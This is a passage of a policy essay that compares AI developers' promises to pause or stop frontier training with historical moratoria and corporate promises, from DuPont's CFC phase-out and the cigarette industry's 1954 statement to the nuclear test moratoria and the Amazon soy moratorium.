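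The third device is a trustee that can stop the work without the board's approval, whereas a bond only makes it expensive to continue. Alder's certificate of incorporation could give the trustee a special share, with the right to replace the directors once the assessors had certified the trigger. Alder's contracts with cloud providers could require the providers to shut down large training jobs on the trustee's written instruction. The trustee would need its own money and lawyers, and the company should not be able to change the arrangement without the trustee's agreement. OpenAI's nonprofit already has some of these rights through its special class of shares, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint directors, but neither has a written duty to use its powers when a safer rival pulls ahead.

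Legal power may not be enough if everyone else in the company is against using it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which then had full authority over the business, dismissed Altman. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. A trustee who ordered Alder to stop training and help Birch would be asking similar staff and investors for a much bigger sacrifice. Before relying on a trustee, Alder should find out whether its staff would stay, and whether its cloud providers would follow the trustee's instruction if its chief executive told them not to.

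## Single companies that promised to stop: leaded petrol, cigarettes, CFCs, seeds and facial recognition

Companies in older industries have also promised to stop selling a product, either if it proved harmful or until someone determined whether it was. None of them posted a bond like Alder's or appointed a trustee, and no court ordered any of them to keep its promise. Their own managers decided what the promise required, usually with a lot of money at stake.

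### Ethyl's suspension and the seven-month inquiry

Petrol containing tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking, first went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation a year later to market it. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and New York City and several other places banned the fuel. In May 1925, when the US Surgeon General held a conference on the additive, Ethyl suspended sales until an official inquiry reported.

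Ethyl's suspension of leaded petrol sales was in some ways a better arrangement than OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, because Ethyl stopped selling before it argued its case, and a committee of seven outside experts appointed by the Surgeon General judged the evidence. In January 1926 the committee found "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the fuel's distribution and use were regulated. Ethyl resumed sales that year.

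The inquiry's design made this result likely. The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men in Ohio, 134 of whom drove on leaded petrol or worked in garages that handled it. Nobody could have used the fuel for even three years. Such a study can detect acute poisoning but will usually miss a slow or uncommon illness. If one in 200 exposed men fell ill during the study period, a group of 134 would include no cases about half the time. The committee also examined no children, so it couldn't learn how low levels of lead affect them.

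Sales would resume unless the committee found harm, so every gap in the evidence helped Ethyl. The committee warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and asked the government to continue the research, but the government did not. For about four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, an industry-paid scientist.

The companies meanwhile reassured the public. According to Multinational Monitor (1990), General Motors' director of research told the president of the American Medical Association that there was "no danger" of lead poisoning from exhaust gases, even after prolonged exposure. In 1927 DuPont, which made the additive, advertised in *Life* magazine to restore its reputation. General Motors' engineers had found that alcohol prevented knocking too, but alcohol was harder to profit from than a patented additive. The United States did not finish removing lead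 from petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

### "We would stop business tomorrow"

By the end of 1953, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. On 4 January 1954 the main American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and said they believed their products were not injurious. They promised to pay for research and cooperate with public health officials, but did not promise to stop selling cigarettes.

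George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, went further in a speech that March. He said that if the company had "any thought or knowledge" that it was selling a harmful product, "we would stop business tomorrow". Read literally, this is the strictest promise in this section, because even a thought of harm would require the company to close by the next day. But only the company's own thoughts or knowledge counted, so it could avoid closing by denying that it had any.

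In 1961 Helmut Wakeham, who ran research at Philip Morris, told colleagues that nearly every class of compound in cigarette smoke contained carcinogens. In 1964 the Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Philip Morris kept selling cigarettes, and Weissman became its chief executive in 1978. The company did not publicly acknowledge the medical consensus on smoking and cancer until 1999, and it continued selling cigarettes after that.

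The cigarette companies used the research they had promised in the Frank Statement as part of their defence. Their joint research body paid for some respectable science, but it also let them say for decades that the harm from smoking was an open question. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. A company that ties its conduct to the state of the evidence has a reason to make the evidence look unsettled, and the cigarette makers had the money to do so.

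### What DuPont promised about CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, cleaned electronic parts and propelled aerosol sprays. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

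DuPont responded by promising to stop production if CFCs were shown to be harmful, though it worded the promise in several ways. Smith (1998) quotes testimony to Congress that DuPont "will stop production" if "credible scientific data" showed that any CFC could not be used without a threat to health. In a *New York Times* advertisement of 30 June 1975, the company said it was "prepared to stop production" if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard from ozone depletion. Maxwell and Briscoe quote a version that also covers threats to the environment.

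The promised act is clear enough, though DuPont set no deadline for it. The trigger depends on what counts as "credible" or "reputable", and the company didn't say who would decide. According to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace campaign paper, the company's chairman was already disputing the ozone theory two weeks after the advertisement, when a trade magazine quoted him as calling it "a science fiction tale".

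### Thirteen years of argument over the evidence

| Date | Finding | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | The National Academy of Sciences supports the theory but advises the government to delay regulation | Kept producing |
| About 1980 | The Academy has forecast that CFCs will deplete ozone by 16% | Helped found an industry alliance to resist wider regulation |
| 1982–1983 | The Academy lowers its forecast to between 2% and 4% | Kept producing, with no research programme on substitutes |
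| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica | Kept producing |
| 1986 | DuPont's own scientists find that growing production would deplete ozone in almost every scenario | Supported a worldwide limit on emissions |
| March 1988 | An international panel finds that ozone has already declined over the northern hemisphere | Announced a total phase-out |

Anyone who took the 1975 wording literally could have demanded in 1976, and certainly by 1980, that DuPont keep its promise. DuPont had a reasonable defence at that stage, because the Academy itself had advised waiting. The Academy's forecast later fell by at least three quarters, so a company that had closed its plants in 1980 would have looked rash.

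But DuPont also came to demand proof that CFCs had already damaged the ozone layer, when the original question was whether they threatened it. In 1979, according to the Greenpeace paper, the company objected that nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion. In 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, objected that there was "no available measure" of how much CFCs had contributed to any change. Such proof could come only after the damage had happened, and because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, the damage would then continue long after production stopped.

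DuPont could not control the evidence against CFCs, though it could dispute it. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that DuPont and 18 other companies had set up a research panel that gave at least $20 million to university and government laboratories. It also describes an industry campaign to discourage federal funding for research likely to produce evidence against CFCs and to blacklist outspoken scientists. The research continued anyway, using satellites, aircraft and Antarctic stations that no chemical company owned.

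In September 1986 DuPont published a position statement saying it would be "prudent to limit" worldwide CFC emissions while research continued. The company still saw no immediate hazard and cited measurements that showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years, but it now thought that settling the main scientific questions could take decades. Production was growing again and regulation looked likely, and DuPont now treated scientific uncertainty, previously its reason to wait, as a reason for a limit, though still not for stopping.

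### Refusal and reversal in March 1988

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. On 22 February 1988 three senators, Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger, challenged DuPont to honour its promise from the 1970s. Heckert replied on 4 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reports that he repeated the promise but said the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

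On 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter, more than the models had predicted. Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the study was public, he and a colleague, Joe Steed, recommended that DuPont cut back CFC production. Senior managers agreed within a week. Heckert wrote to the senators again on 24 March, 20 days after his refusal, to announce "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of CFCs.

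The letter of 4 March looks odd because McFarland, one of the company's own experts, was on the panel. The panel was only 11 days from publishing, so he must have had a good idea of what it would report. He may have had to keep the findings confidential, or Heckert may not have asked him.

The second letter contained no end date, and DuPont continued to make CFCs for more than seven years. In March 1993 it said it would stop by the end of 1994. Roberts (1994) reports that it then agreed to continue until the end of 1995 at the Clinton administration's request. Smith regards this as a broken promise. DuPont replied that governments and customers still needed the chemicals, and that it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986.

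If DuPont had stopped making CFCs immediately, people would have had no coolant for refrigerators and air conditioners they already owned, so a gradual phase-out was defensible. But DuPont had not mentioned a phase-out in 1975 and had let the public believe that it would simply stop. An AI developer that promises to stop could face a similar problem with customers who depend on its existing models, and would do better to say in advance whether it will continue to serve them.

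### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont has always said that the science led to its decision. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week the company decided. In 2007 DuPont still described its commitment as voluntary and unilateral. The timing supports this account. The treaty was already six months old when DuPont decided, and the company's position in substitutes can hardly have changed in 20 days, whereas the evidence had changed a great deal.

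The evidence also made tighter regulation more likely. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that Congress was already considering a bill to go beyond the Montreal Protocol. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's managers knew that the panel's findings would soon speed up the official timetable. They also report that Malloy, a vice president who wanted DuPont to get most of the credit, warned colleagues that other producers would announce their withdrawal first if DuPont did nothing.

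The treaty had reduced the sales DuPont would lose by keeping its promise. The company already expected to lose about half of its American production, so the new commitment concerned only the other half. The treaty also restrained its competitors. When the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, DuPont lost a third of its CFC business, by Smith's account, while European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. After that, DuPont insisted that any further limits be international. Like Anthropic in 2026, it did not want to restrain itself alone, and by 1988 the treaty meant it did not have to.

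Historians disagree most about substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that CFCs had become barely profitable, whereas the replacements would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few companies could make them. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available, so in their view DuPont needed governments to create the market. Dialogue Earth adds that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents on substitutes around the time of the treaty. In 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of a "billion-pound market".

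The historian Edward Parson rejects the popular account that DuPont had a secret breakthrough and then supported the treaty to hurt its rivals. In a reply published in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he traces that claim to a 1993 paper that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, a British competitor. DuPont and the other producers had stopped researching substitutes around 1980, and according to Parson the crucial advances all came after governments agreed to the 50% cut. American producers complained bitterly about that cut throughout the negotiations.

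The spending figures mostly support Parson. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, revived the programme in 1986, and then committed more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. The largest sums therefore came after the treaty. But DuPont could still have expected to beat its rivals before its substitutes were ready. It knew which chemicals were promising, had more money than most of its rivals to develop them, and wrote in 1986 that it could introduce alternatives in about five years if it had the incentive.

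The most plausible explanation is that DuPont acted when it did because of the panel's report, and could afford to because of the treaty and the prospect of substitutes. CFCs were also only about 2% of its sales, and DuPont later told shareholders that ceasing production "would have no meaningful impact on our financial results".

The promise probably had a small effect on DuPont's decision. DuPont said that the senators' letter had not influenced it, but when its officials visited senators to explain the new policy, they pointedly left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter. Without the old promise, the senators would have had less to embarrass the company with. But Smith argues that the promise had also helped DuPont in the 1970s by gaining it credibility and slowing the move towards a ban. Smith suggests that DuPont should have published objective standards of proof in advance and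 committed to stopping when the evidence met them. That would have been hard to do well in 1975, but even a rough figure for forecast depletion would have given the senators a clearer standard than the word "reputable".

DuPont gave up CFCs in the hope of dominating the market for substitutes, but it did not make all the profits it expected. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed some of the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted several of the substitutes.

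### Monsanto's sterile seeds

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton seed company, received a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seeds, so that farmers could not save seed to plant the next year. Critics called it "Terminator" technology. Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, attracted most of the anger.

On 4 October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, wrote to the president of the Rockefeller Foundation that the company was making "a public commitment not to commercialize sterile seed technologies". He attached no condition, so nobody had to judge whether a trigger had been met. However, he kept open the option of technology that would switch off only a valuable added trait and leave the seed fertile.

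Monsanto never sold sterile seeds, and neither has anyone else. Its promise was unconditional and had a clear subject, but the company has never had much to gain by breaking it. When Monsanto made the promise, the technology was years from the market, and the company could already use patents and contracts to stop farmers from saving seed. By the time it bought Delta and Pine Land in 2007, it had published a narrower version that covered only food crops and so left out cotton. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, has said that it will keep the commitment.

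### Three moratoria on facial recognition

In June 2020, two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, three technology companies limited their facial recognition businesses within four days of one another. Researchers had already found that some systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces.

| Company | Promise | Until when | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | No longer offer general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software | No end date | Won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics platform that was to include face matching |
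| Amazon, 10 June | No police use of its Rekognition software | One year, to give Congress time to legislate | Extended in 2021 "until further notice"; Amazon denied in January 2024 that it had relaxed the ban |
| Microsoft, 11 June | No sales to American police departments | A national law grounded in human rights | Congress had passed no such law by 2024, when Microsoft wrote a related ban into the terms of its Azure OpenAI service |

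Amazon and Microsoft appear to have kept their promises, but much depends on the wording, and Amazon and IBM each interpreted their own promise in a way that allowed a sale. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition software. Amazon replied that the software had many other features and that its moratorium covered face comparison by police in criminal investigations. IBM argued that the British system was not "general-purpose".

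Microsoft said in 2020 that it did not sell facial recognition to American police departments, so it gave up only possible future sales. The police could also buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, which made no such promise. Kaplan described this problem when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The three companies avoided being associated with a controversial use of the technology, but police went on using it.

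### What separated the promises that companies kept

| Case | Who controlled the evidence | Was there a substitute? | Was regulation near? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | A government committee, then researchers paid by the industry | Yes, but less profitable | Local bans, but no federal one | Sales resumed within about a year |
| Cigarettes | Outside scientists, with rival research paid for by the companies | None that would preserve the business | Warning labels, but no ban | Philip Morris never stopped |
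| CFCs | Mostly outside scientists | Yes, but about five years away | Yes, with a treaty signed and stricter laws pending | DuPont stopped after about 20 years |
| Sterile seeds | Not important, as the promise had no trigger | Yes, patents and contracts | Some governments were hostile | Kept so far, with narrower wording |
| Facial recognition | Outside researchers and government testers | Companies had other products to sell | City bans, but no federal law | Largely kept, on the companies' own readings |

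Independent evidence mattered, but it was not enough to make a company keep its promise. Philip Morris and DuPont had each promised to stop if its product proved harmful, and each then faced an authoritative independent report, Philip Morris in 1964 and DuPont in 1988. Only DuPont stopped. CFCs made up 2% of its sales, and it could move to another product under a treaty that also bound its rivals. Cigarettes were nearly all of Philip Morris's business, and no ban was imminent. What each company stood to lose seems to explain the difference better than the wording of their promises, since Philip Morris's promise was the stricter of the two.

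On this comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic look more like Philip Morris than DuPont, because frontier models are nearly their whole business. They have a partial substitute, since a developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models, but those lose value as competitors improve. Google earns most of its money elsewhere and might find it easier to stop. Regulation that bound every developer would bring all three closer to DuPont's position in 1988.

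These companies promised only to stop, and none offered to help a competitor. DuPont came closest in practice when, from late 1987, it and other CFC producers jointly tested the safety of possible replacements. Falkner counts 13 companies among the founding members of their programmes. They cooperated only on testing and competed fiercely to sell the replacements. Some of DuPont's customers shared more freely. Smith describes how electronics companies, including AT&T and IBM, shared their methods for doing without CFCs with anyone who wanted them. But these companies used CFCs rather than selling them, so they gave away little that their competitors could use against them.

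Five cases are too few to separate the effects of evidence, substitutes and regulation, especially as DuPont had all three in its favour by 1988. They are also a biased sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies keep such promises. Historians write about firms that deceived the public or reversed themselves dramatically, and journalists covered the facial recognition promises because of the protests. A company that quietly kept or forgot a promise to drop a dangerous product would attract little attention.

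## Moratoria that depended on others

DuPont gave up CFCs only once a treaty restrained its competitors too. Scientists, governments and companies have also tried to hold back together without a treaty, each expecting the others to do something similar. Some of these arrangements lasted decades, and at least one never took effect.

### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. On 26 July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter calling for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one gave bacteria types of antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses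 to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The letter advised only caution for a third kind, which used other animal DNA.

The halt was to last until researchers understood the hazards better or could contain them, so it had no fixed end date. But the letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), so those who stopped waited only seven months for a decision. The meeting replaced most of the halt with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need better sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines modelled on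 these recommendations and made compliance a condition of its grants.

Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another. A biologist who did a forbidden experiment could not have published it without revealing the violation. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique, signed the letter, so the people with the biggest lead were among those who paused. Most American laboratories also relied on the same public funders. Two of these, the NIH and the National Science Foundation, supported the Asilomar meeting, according to its *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

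The leaders also gave up little by pausing. They could continue with other experiments, and Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause.

Compliance slipped a little once researchers were competing. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public did not learn of the breach until months later. It was minor, since the NIH certified the plasmid soon afterwards. Still, a few teams were competing for a valuable product, so the situation resembled the AI race more than the biology of 1974 did.

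### The unwritten test moratorium of 1958–61

The Cold War nuclear powers are a closer parallel, because they were rivals who distrusted each other and thought falling behind could be fatal. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks opened on 31 October. Time reported that the United States carried out a last series of small tests in Nevada just before the deadline.

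Eisenhower's condition failed within a week. *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958) disclosed on 7 November that the Soviet Union was still testing. Applied strictly, his condition would have ended the moratorium then. Eisenhower declared the United States free of its offer but chose to keep to it for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped, and none of the three nuclear powers (Britain was the third) tested again for almost three years.

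The nuclear testing moratorium remained fragile because the three governments had signed no agreement and had no inspectors. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet leaders feared that on-site inspections could expose how greatly they had exaggerated the number of weapons they could deliver. Seismographs could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so officials who suspected cheating could not be proved wrong. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure on Eisenhower and then Kennedy to resume testing.

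Eisenhower let the formal American commitment expire at the end of 1959. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he said he considered the country "free to resume" testing but promised to announce it before doing so. He added that weapons research and "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue, and scientists at Los Alamos later conducted a few dozen secret experiments with tiny nuclear yields. The Soviet government had said it would not test unless the Western powers did. From then on, the moratorium rested on separate statements that each government could withdraw on its own.

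France had not promised to stop testing, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union regarded France as part of the Western alliance and later cited the French tests as a reason to resume its own.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that American intelligence knew of the announcement beforehand, and the White House condemned it about two hours after the broadcast. The first explosion came on 1 September, and by the end of October the Soviet Union had set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. A series like that takes more than two days to organise, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing while the moratorium was still in force.

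Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, but the United States did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. It had kept its laboratories working but was not ready for a large series of tests. The Soviet Union gained several months to do experiments that the United States could not yet match. To prevent the same thing during an AI pause, an evaluator would have to look for preparations, such as reserved chips and finished training data, as well as training itself.

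### The Soviet Union stops alone, 1985–87

In June 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed to President Reagan that both countries halt nuclear testing. He stopped Soviet testing on 6 August, initially until the new year, and offered to extend the halt if the United States also stopped. The United States kept testing and had carried out 23 more tests by December 1986, according to a secret memo to the Soviet leadership, held in translation by the Wilson Center (1986).

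*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) traces the refusal partly to a promise that an earlier Soviet leader broke in 1961, which still made Soviet promises less credible 24 years later. Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador to Moscow, remembered that many of Reagan's officials were determined "never to be taken in again".

The timing also looked suspicious. The United States was modernising its nuclear forces, whereas the Soviet programme had slowed, and some American policymakers believed that the Soviet Union had carried out unusually many tests just before it stopped. Reagan told reporters that a mutual halt would leave his country unable to catch up. Gorbachev also published his offer a day after sending it to Reagan, which made it look like propaganda to the White House. If an AI developer finishes a large training run and then proposes a general pause,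 its rivals will likewise object that the pause would leave them unable to catch up, and they may well be right.

The United States gave verification as one of its reasons for refusing to stop nuclear testing. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if both sides stopped, though Time called the proposal deliberately vague. That same month, Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing as long as its security depended on nuclear weapons. Better inspection could not have produced a joint halt while he held that view. The embedded evaluators that AI developers have accepted face a similar limit, because they can only reassure a rival that already wants to stop.

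Gorbachev kept the moratorium going longer than his conditions required. In April 1986, after another American test, his government declared itself free of the commitment, but it did not test and soon extended the halt. By December it was saying that it could not "show unilateral restraint indefinitely", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1986), which also reported pressure from the Soviet military. The government promised to resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union did so later that month.

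The halt had lasted almost 19 months, far longer than any developer's pause in 2026, but it required relatively little sacrifice from a country whose weapons programme had already slowed. Bidgood and Revill think the halt helped revive talks on testing limits. In 1988 the two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties that had been waiting since the 1970s. Gorbachev did not get what he had asked for, but he may have made a later agreement easier.

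### The European Union's offer of 30%

In 2007 the European Union committed to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever anyone else did. It also offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately", in EUbusiness's wording.

"Comparable" could mean the same percentage cut, the same cost relative to income or the same emissions per person. The size of a percentage cut also depended on the starting year. In the Copenhagen climate negotiations of 2009, the United States offered a 17% cut from its 2005 level, which was about 4% below its 1990 level. Russia offered 15% to 25% below 1990, but its emissions had already fallen by about a third when Soviet industry collapsed, so it could have met the target while increasing its emissions.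 The European Commission had suggested considering income, population, past efforts and the scope for further cuts, but governments never agreed on how to combine these into a test.

In January 2010 an informal Commission paper seen by Reuters (2010) concluded that the "comparability criteria" were not met, mainly because of the American and Russian offers. This was fair on almost any definition, but the vague wording meant that no foreign government could work out what it would have to offer to obtain the extra European cut, and the EU never had to say how far short the others were. The offer was also a weak incentive, since the extra ten percentage points amounted to only about 1% of world emissions.

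The EU kept the offer open after Copenhagen, and its conditions let opponents avoid arguing about the merits. In May 2010 the Commission reported that the recession had made deep cuts cheaper. It estimated that a 30% cut would cost €81 billion a year by 2020, compared with its earlier estimate of €70 billion for a 20% cut. It repeated that the conditions were "clearly not met", according to EU Monitor. Connie Hedegaard, the climate commissioner, called the choice "a political decision" for when the timing and conditions were right. Bellona (2010) reports that Germany, Poland and Italy led the opposition. France's industry minister said that the EU was ready to adopt 30% if other major economies made comparable undertakings, a position he could take without expecting to pay for it.

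Governments never declared the condition met, and the offer lapsed in 2020. European emissions that year were more than 30% below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic. Europe could evidently have gone well beyond 20%, but by then it could not use the extra cut to persuade anyone else to act.

Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is similarly vague, because the company has not published a test that a rival could try to pass.

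### Sixty years without whiskey on the radio

American spirits makers agreed through their trade association not to advertise on radio, starting in 1936, or on television, starting in 1948, though no federal law required it. Anyone with a radio or television could check whether they complied, and all the companies saved the cost of advertising against one another. They also had reason to fear that Congress would intervene if they broke the agreement.

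The ban did not cover beer and wine, whose makers advertised freely. Spirits sales had been falling for about 15 years by 1996, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*. That March, Seagram showed a commercial for its Crown Royal whisky during a little-watched equestrian event on cable TV. A campaigner quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Bucks Voluntary Ban on TV Advertising With Spot on Cable* (1996) saw this as a way "to test the water". In June, Seagram advertised on a broadcast station in Corpus Christi, Texas, and complained that the ban penalised spirits.

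Allied Domecq had defected before Seagram. The Los Angeles Times (1996) mentions that it had already been running advertisements for its Presidente brandy. Seagram seems to have differed in using an English-language station, where its competitors and Congress would notice.

The association had no effective way to punish a large member. President Clinton asked the industry to keep the ban, and a congressman proposed making it law, but the Federal Communications Commission had no jurisdiction over liquor advertising. On 7 November 1996, about eight months after the first Crown Royal commercial, the association dropped the ban for all members. The others then had to choose between running their own commercials and leaving the audience to Seagram.

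Television companies held out longer than the distillers. Their refusal to carry liquor advertisements did not depend on the distillers, and they needed regulators' goodwill. In December 2001, NBC became the first broadcast network to accept one, for Smirnoff vodka. It dropped the plan in March 2002 after criticism from doctors and threats of congressional hearings, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC halts liquor ad plan*. Cloud providers could similarly help maintain an AI pause by refusing to host the forbidden training runs, although several are also AI developers or own stakes in one.

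### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In 2006 Greenpeace linked soy to the destruction of the Amazon, and foreign buyers pressured soy traders. The main traders in Brazil, including Cargill, Bunge and ADM, promised not to buy soy from newly cleared Amazon land. The cut-off date for clearing later became July 2008. A trader that kept this promise alone would have lost suppliers to competitors while farmers went on clearing forest. When nearly all the big buyers refused this soy, a farmer who cleared land to grow it had trouble selling the crop.

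The traders and environmental groups compared satellite images of cleared forest with the places where soy was growing. Auditors then checked whether the traders had bought soy from farms on the cleared land. Cleared land is hard to hide and stays visible for years.

Deforestation fell by 69% between 2009 and 2022 in the districts monitored, while the area planted with soy more than quadrupled, according to government figures in TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*. The moratorium does not account for all of that decline, because the government was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly. AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws* (2026) reports on a study published in *Science* in July 2026, which estimated that the moratorium itself cut deforestation in areas at risk by 35% over its first decade, without hurting productivity. That is a large effect,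 and the evidence for it is much better than for most voluntary pledges.

Farmers objected that the traders were stricter than the law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their property. Their allies in Congress complained to Brazil's competition authority, Cade. In August 2025 Cade opened an investigation of 30 traders and two industry associations, saying that the pact might be a purchasing cartel. According to Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy*, it ordered the traders' working group to stop auditing and publishing reports. Without the audits and reports, no trader could have known whether its competitors were still complying. Cade suspended the order in September, and a Supreme Court judge then froze all cases about the pact's legality.

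A tax law did more damage to the moratorium than the antitrust case did. From 1 January 2026, the state of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest grain producer, withheld tax benefits from companies that took part in private agreements stricter than environmental law. Members of the moratorium had received at least 4.7 billion reais in such benefits from 2019 to 2024, about 28% of the total granted by the state's programme, according to Veja's *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória*. The big traders left the moratorium that January.

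In August 2026 the Supreme Court held that the moratorium was lawful and closed the cartel cases. It also upheld the state tax laws, so traders may keep such a promise if they are willing to bear the tax cost. Ámbito's *Alerta ambiental* reports that the head of the traders' association thinks they are unlikely to rejoin.

It is too early to tell how the withdrawal has affected the forest. The *Science* study projects up to 1.4 million extra hectares of deforestation over ten years. The farmers' association points out that deforestation fell by 38% in the first half of 2026, after the traders left. But six months is a short time to plan, clear and plant new fields, and the traders say they still apply their own purchasing rules.

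### Nine vaccine makers and their regulator

In the summer of 2020 President Trump said he was optimistic that a Covid-19 vaccine would be ready by the election on 3 November. The head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the Financial Times that the agency might authorise one before large-scale trials were complete. Each company developing a vaccine then had to consider that a competitor might apply early and win approval.

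On 8 September nine companies developing Covid-19 vaccines, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, jointly promised to seek approval only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study" (quoted in Dyer, *Covid-19*). Phase 3 is the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The companies signed together, so none had to commit first, as in an assurance contract. According to Fierce Biotech, they were working on all the major vaccines expected in the United States over the next nine months. Russia had already approved a vaccine without a completed Phase 3 trial, but that vaccine was not competing for American approval.

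A company could have moved hastily without breaking the pledge, because it can analyse a Phase 3 trial before the trial ends. Pfizer had planned a first look at its results after only 32 participants had caught Covid-19. A strong result at that point might have counted as "demonstrating" efficacy, though it would have provided little evidence about safety. The companies had said that their trials would meet the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA, so the regulator could decide what counted as "demonstrating".

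The FDA did so on 6 October, when it published guidance asking for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. That made an application before the election practically impossible. Pfizer also dropped the early analysis after discussions with the agency. The company announced results on 9 November, applied on 20 November and received authorisation on 11 December. Moderna applied on 30 November and received authorisation on 18 December.

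The companies kept their word, but the pledge probably did not delay any of them, because the FDA could have rejected an early application and a vaccine that people distrusted would have sold badly. The pledge may have mattered more to the regulator, because officials under political pressure could point out that the industry did not want an early decision.

### What the lasting cases had in common

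| Case | Parties | Trigger or condition | Monitoring | Penalty | Duration | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | The few laboratories able to do the work | Halt until the hazards were better understood | Colleagues and journals | Disgrace, and from 1976 loss of grants | 7 months | Asilomar replaced it with rules |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | 3 governments | The others do not test | Remote sensors, no inspectors | The others resume | Almost 3 years | The Soviet Union resumed |
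| Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | 1 government | Continuation tied to American restraint | Remote sensors | None | Almost 19 months | The United States kept testing |
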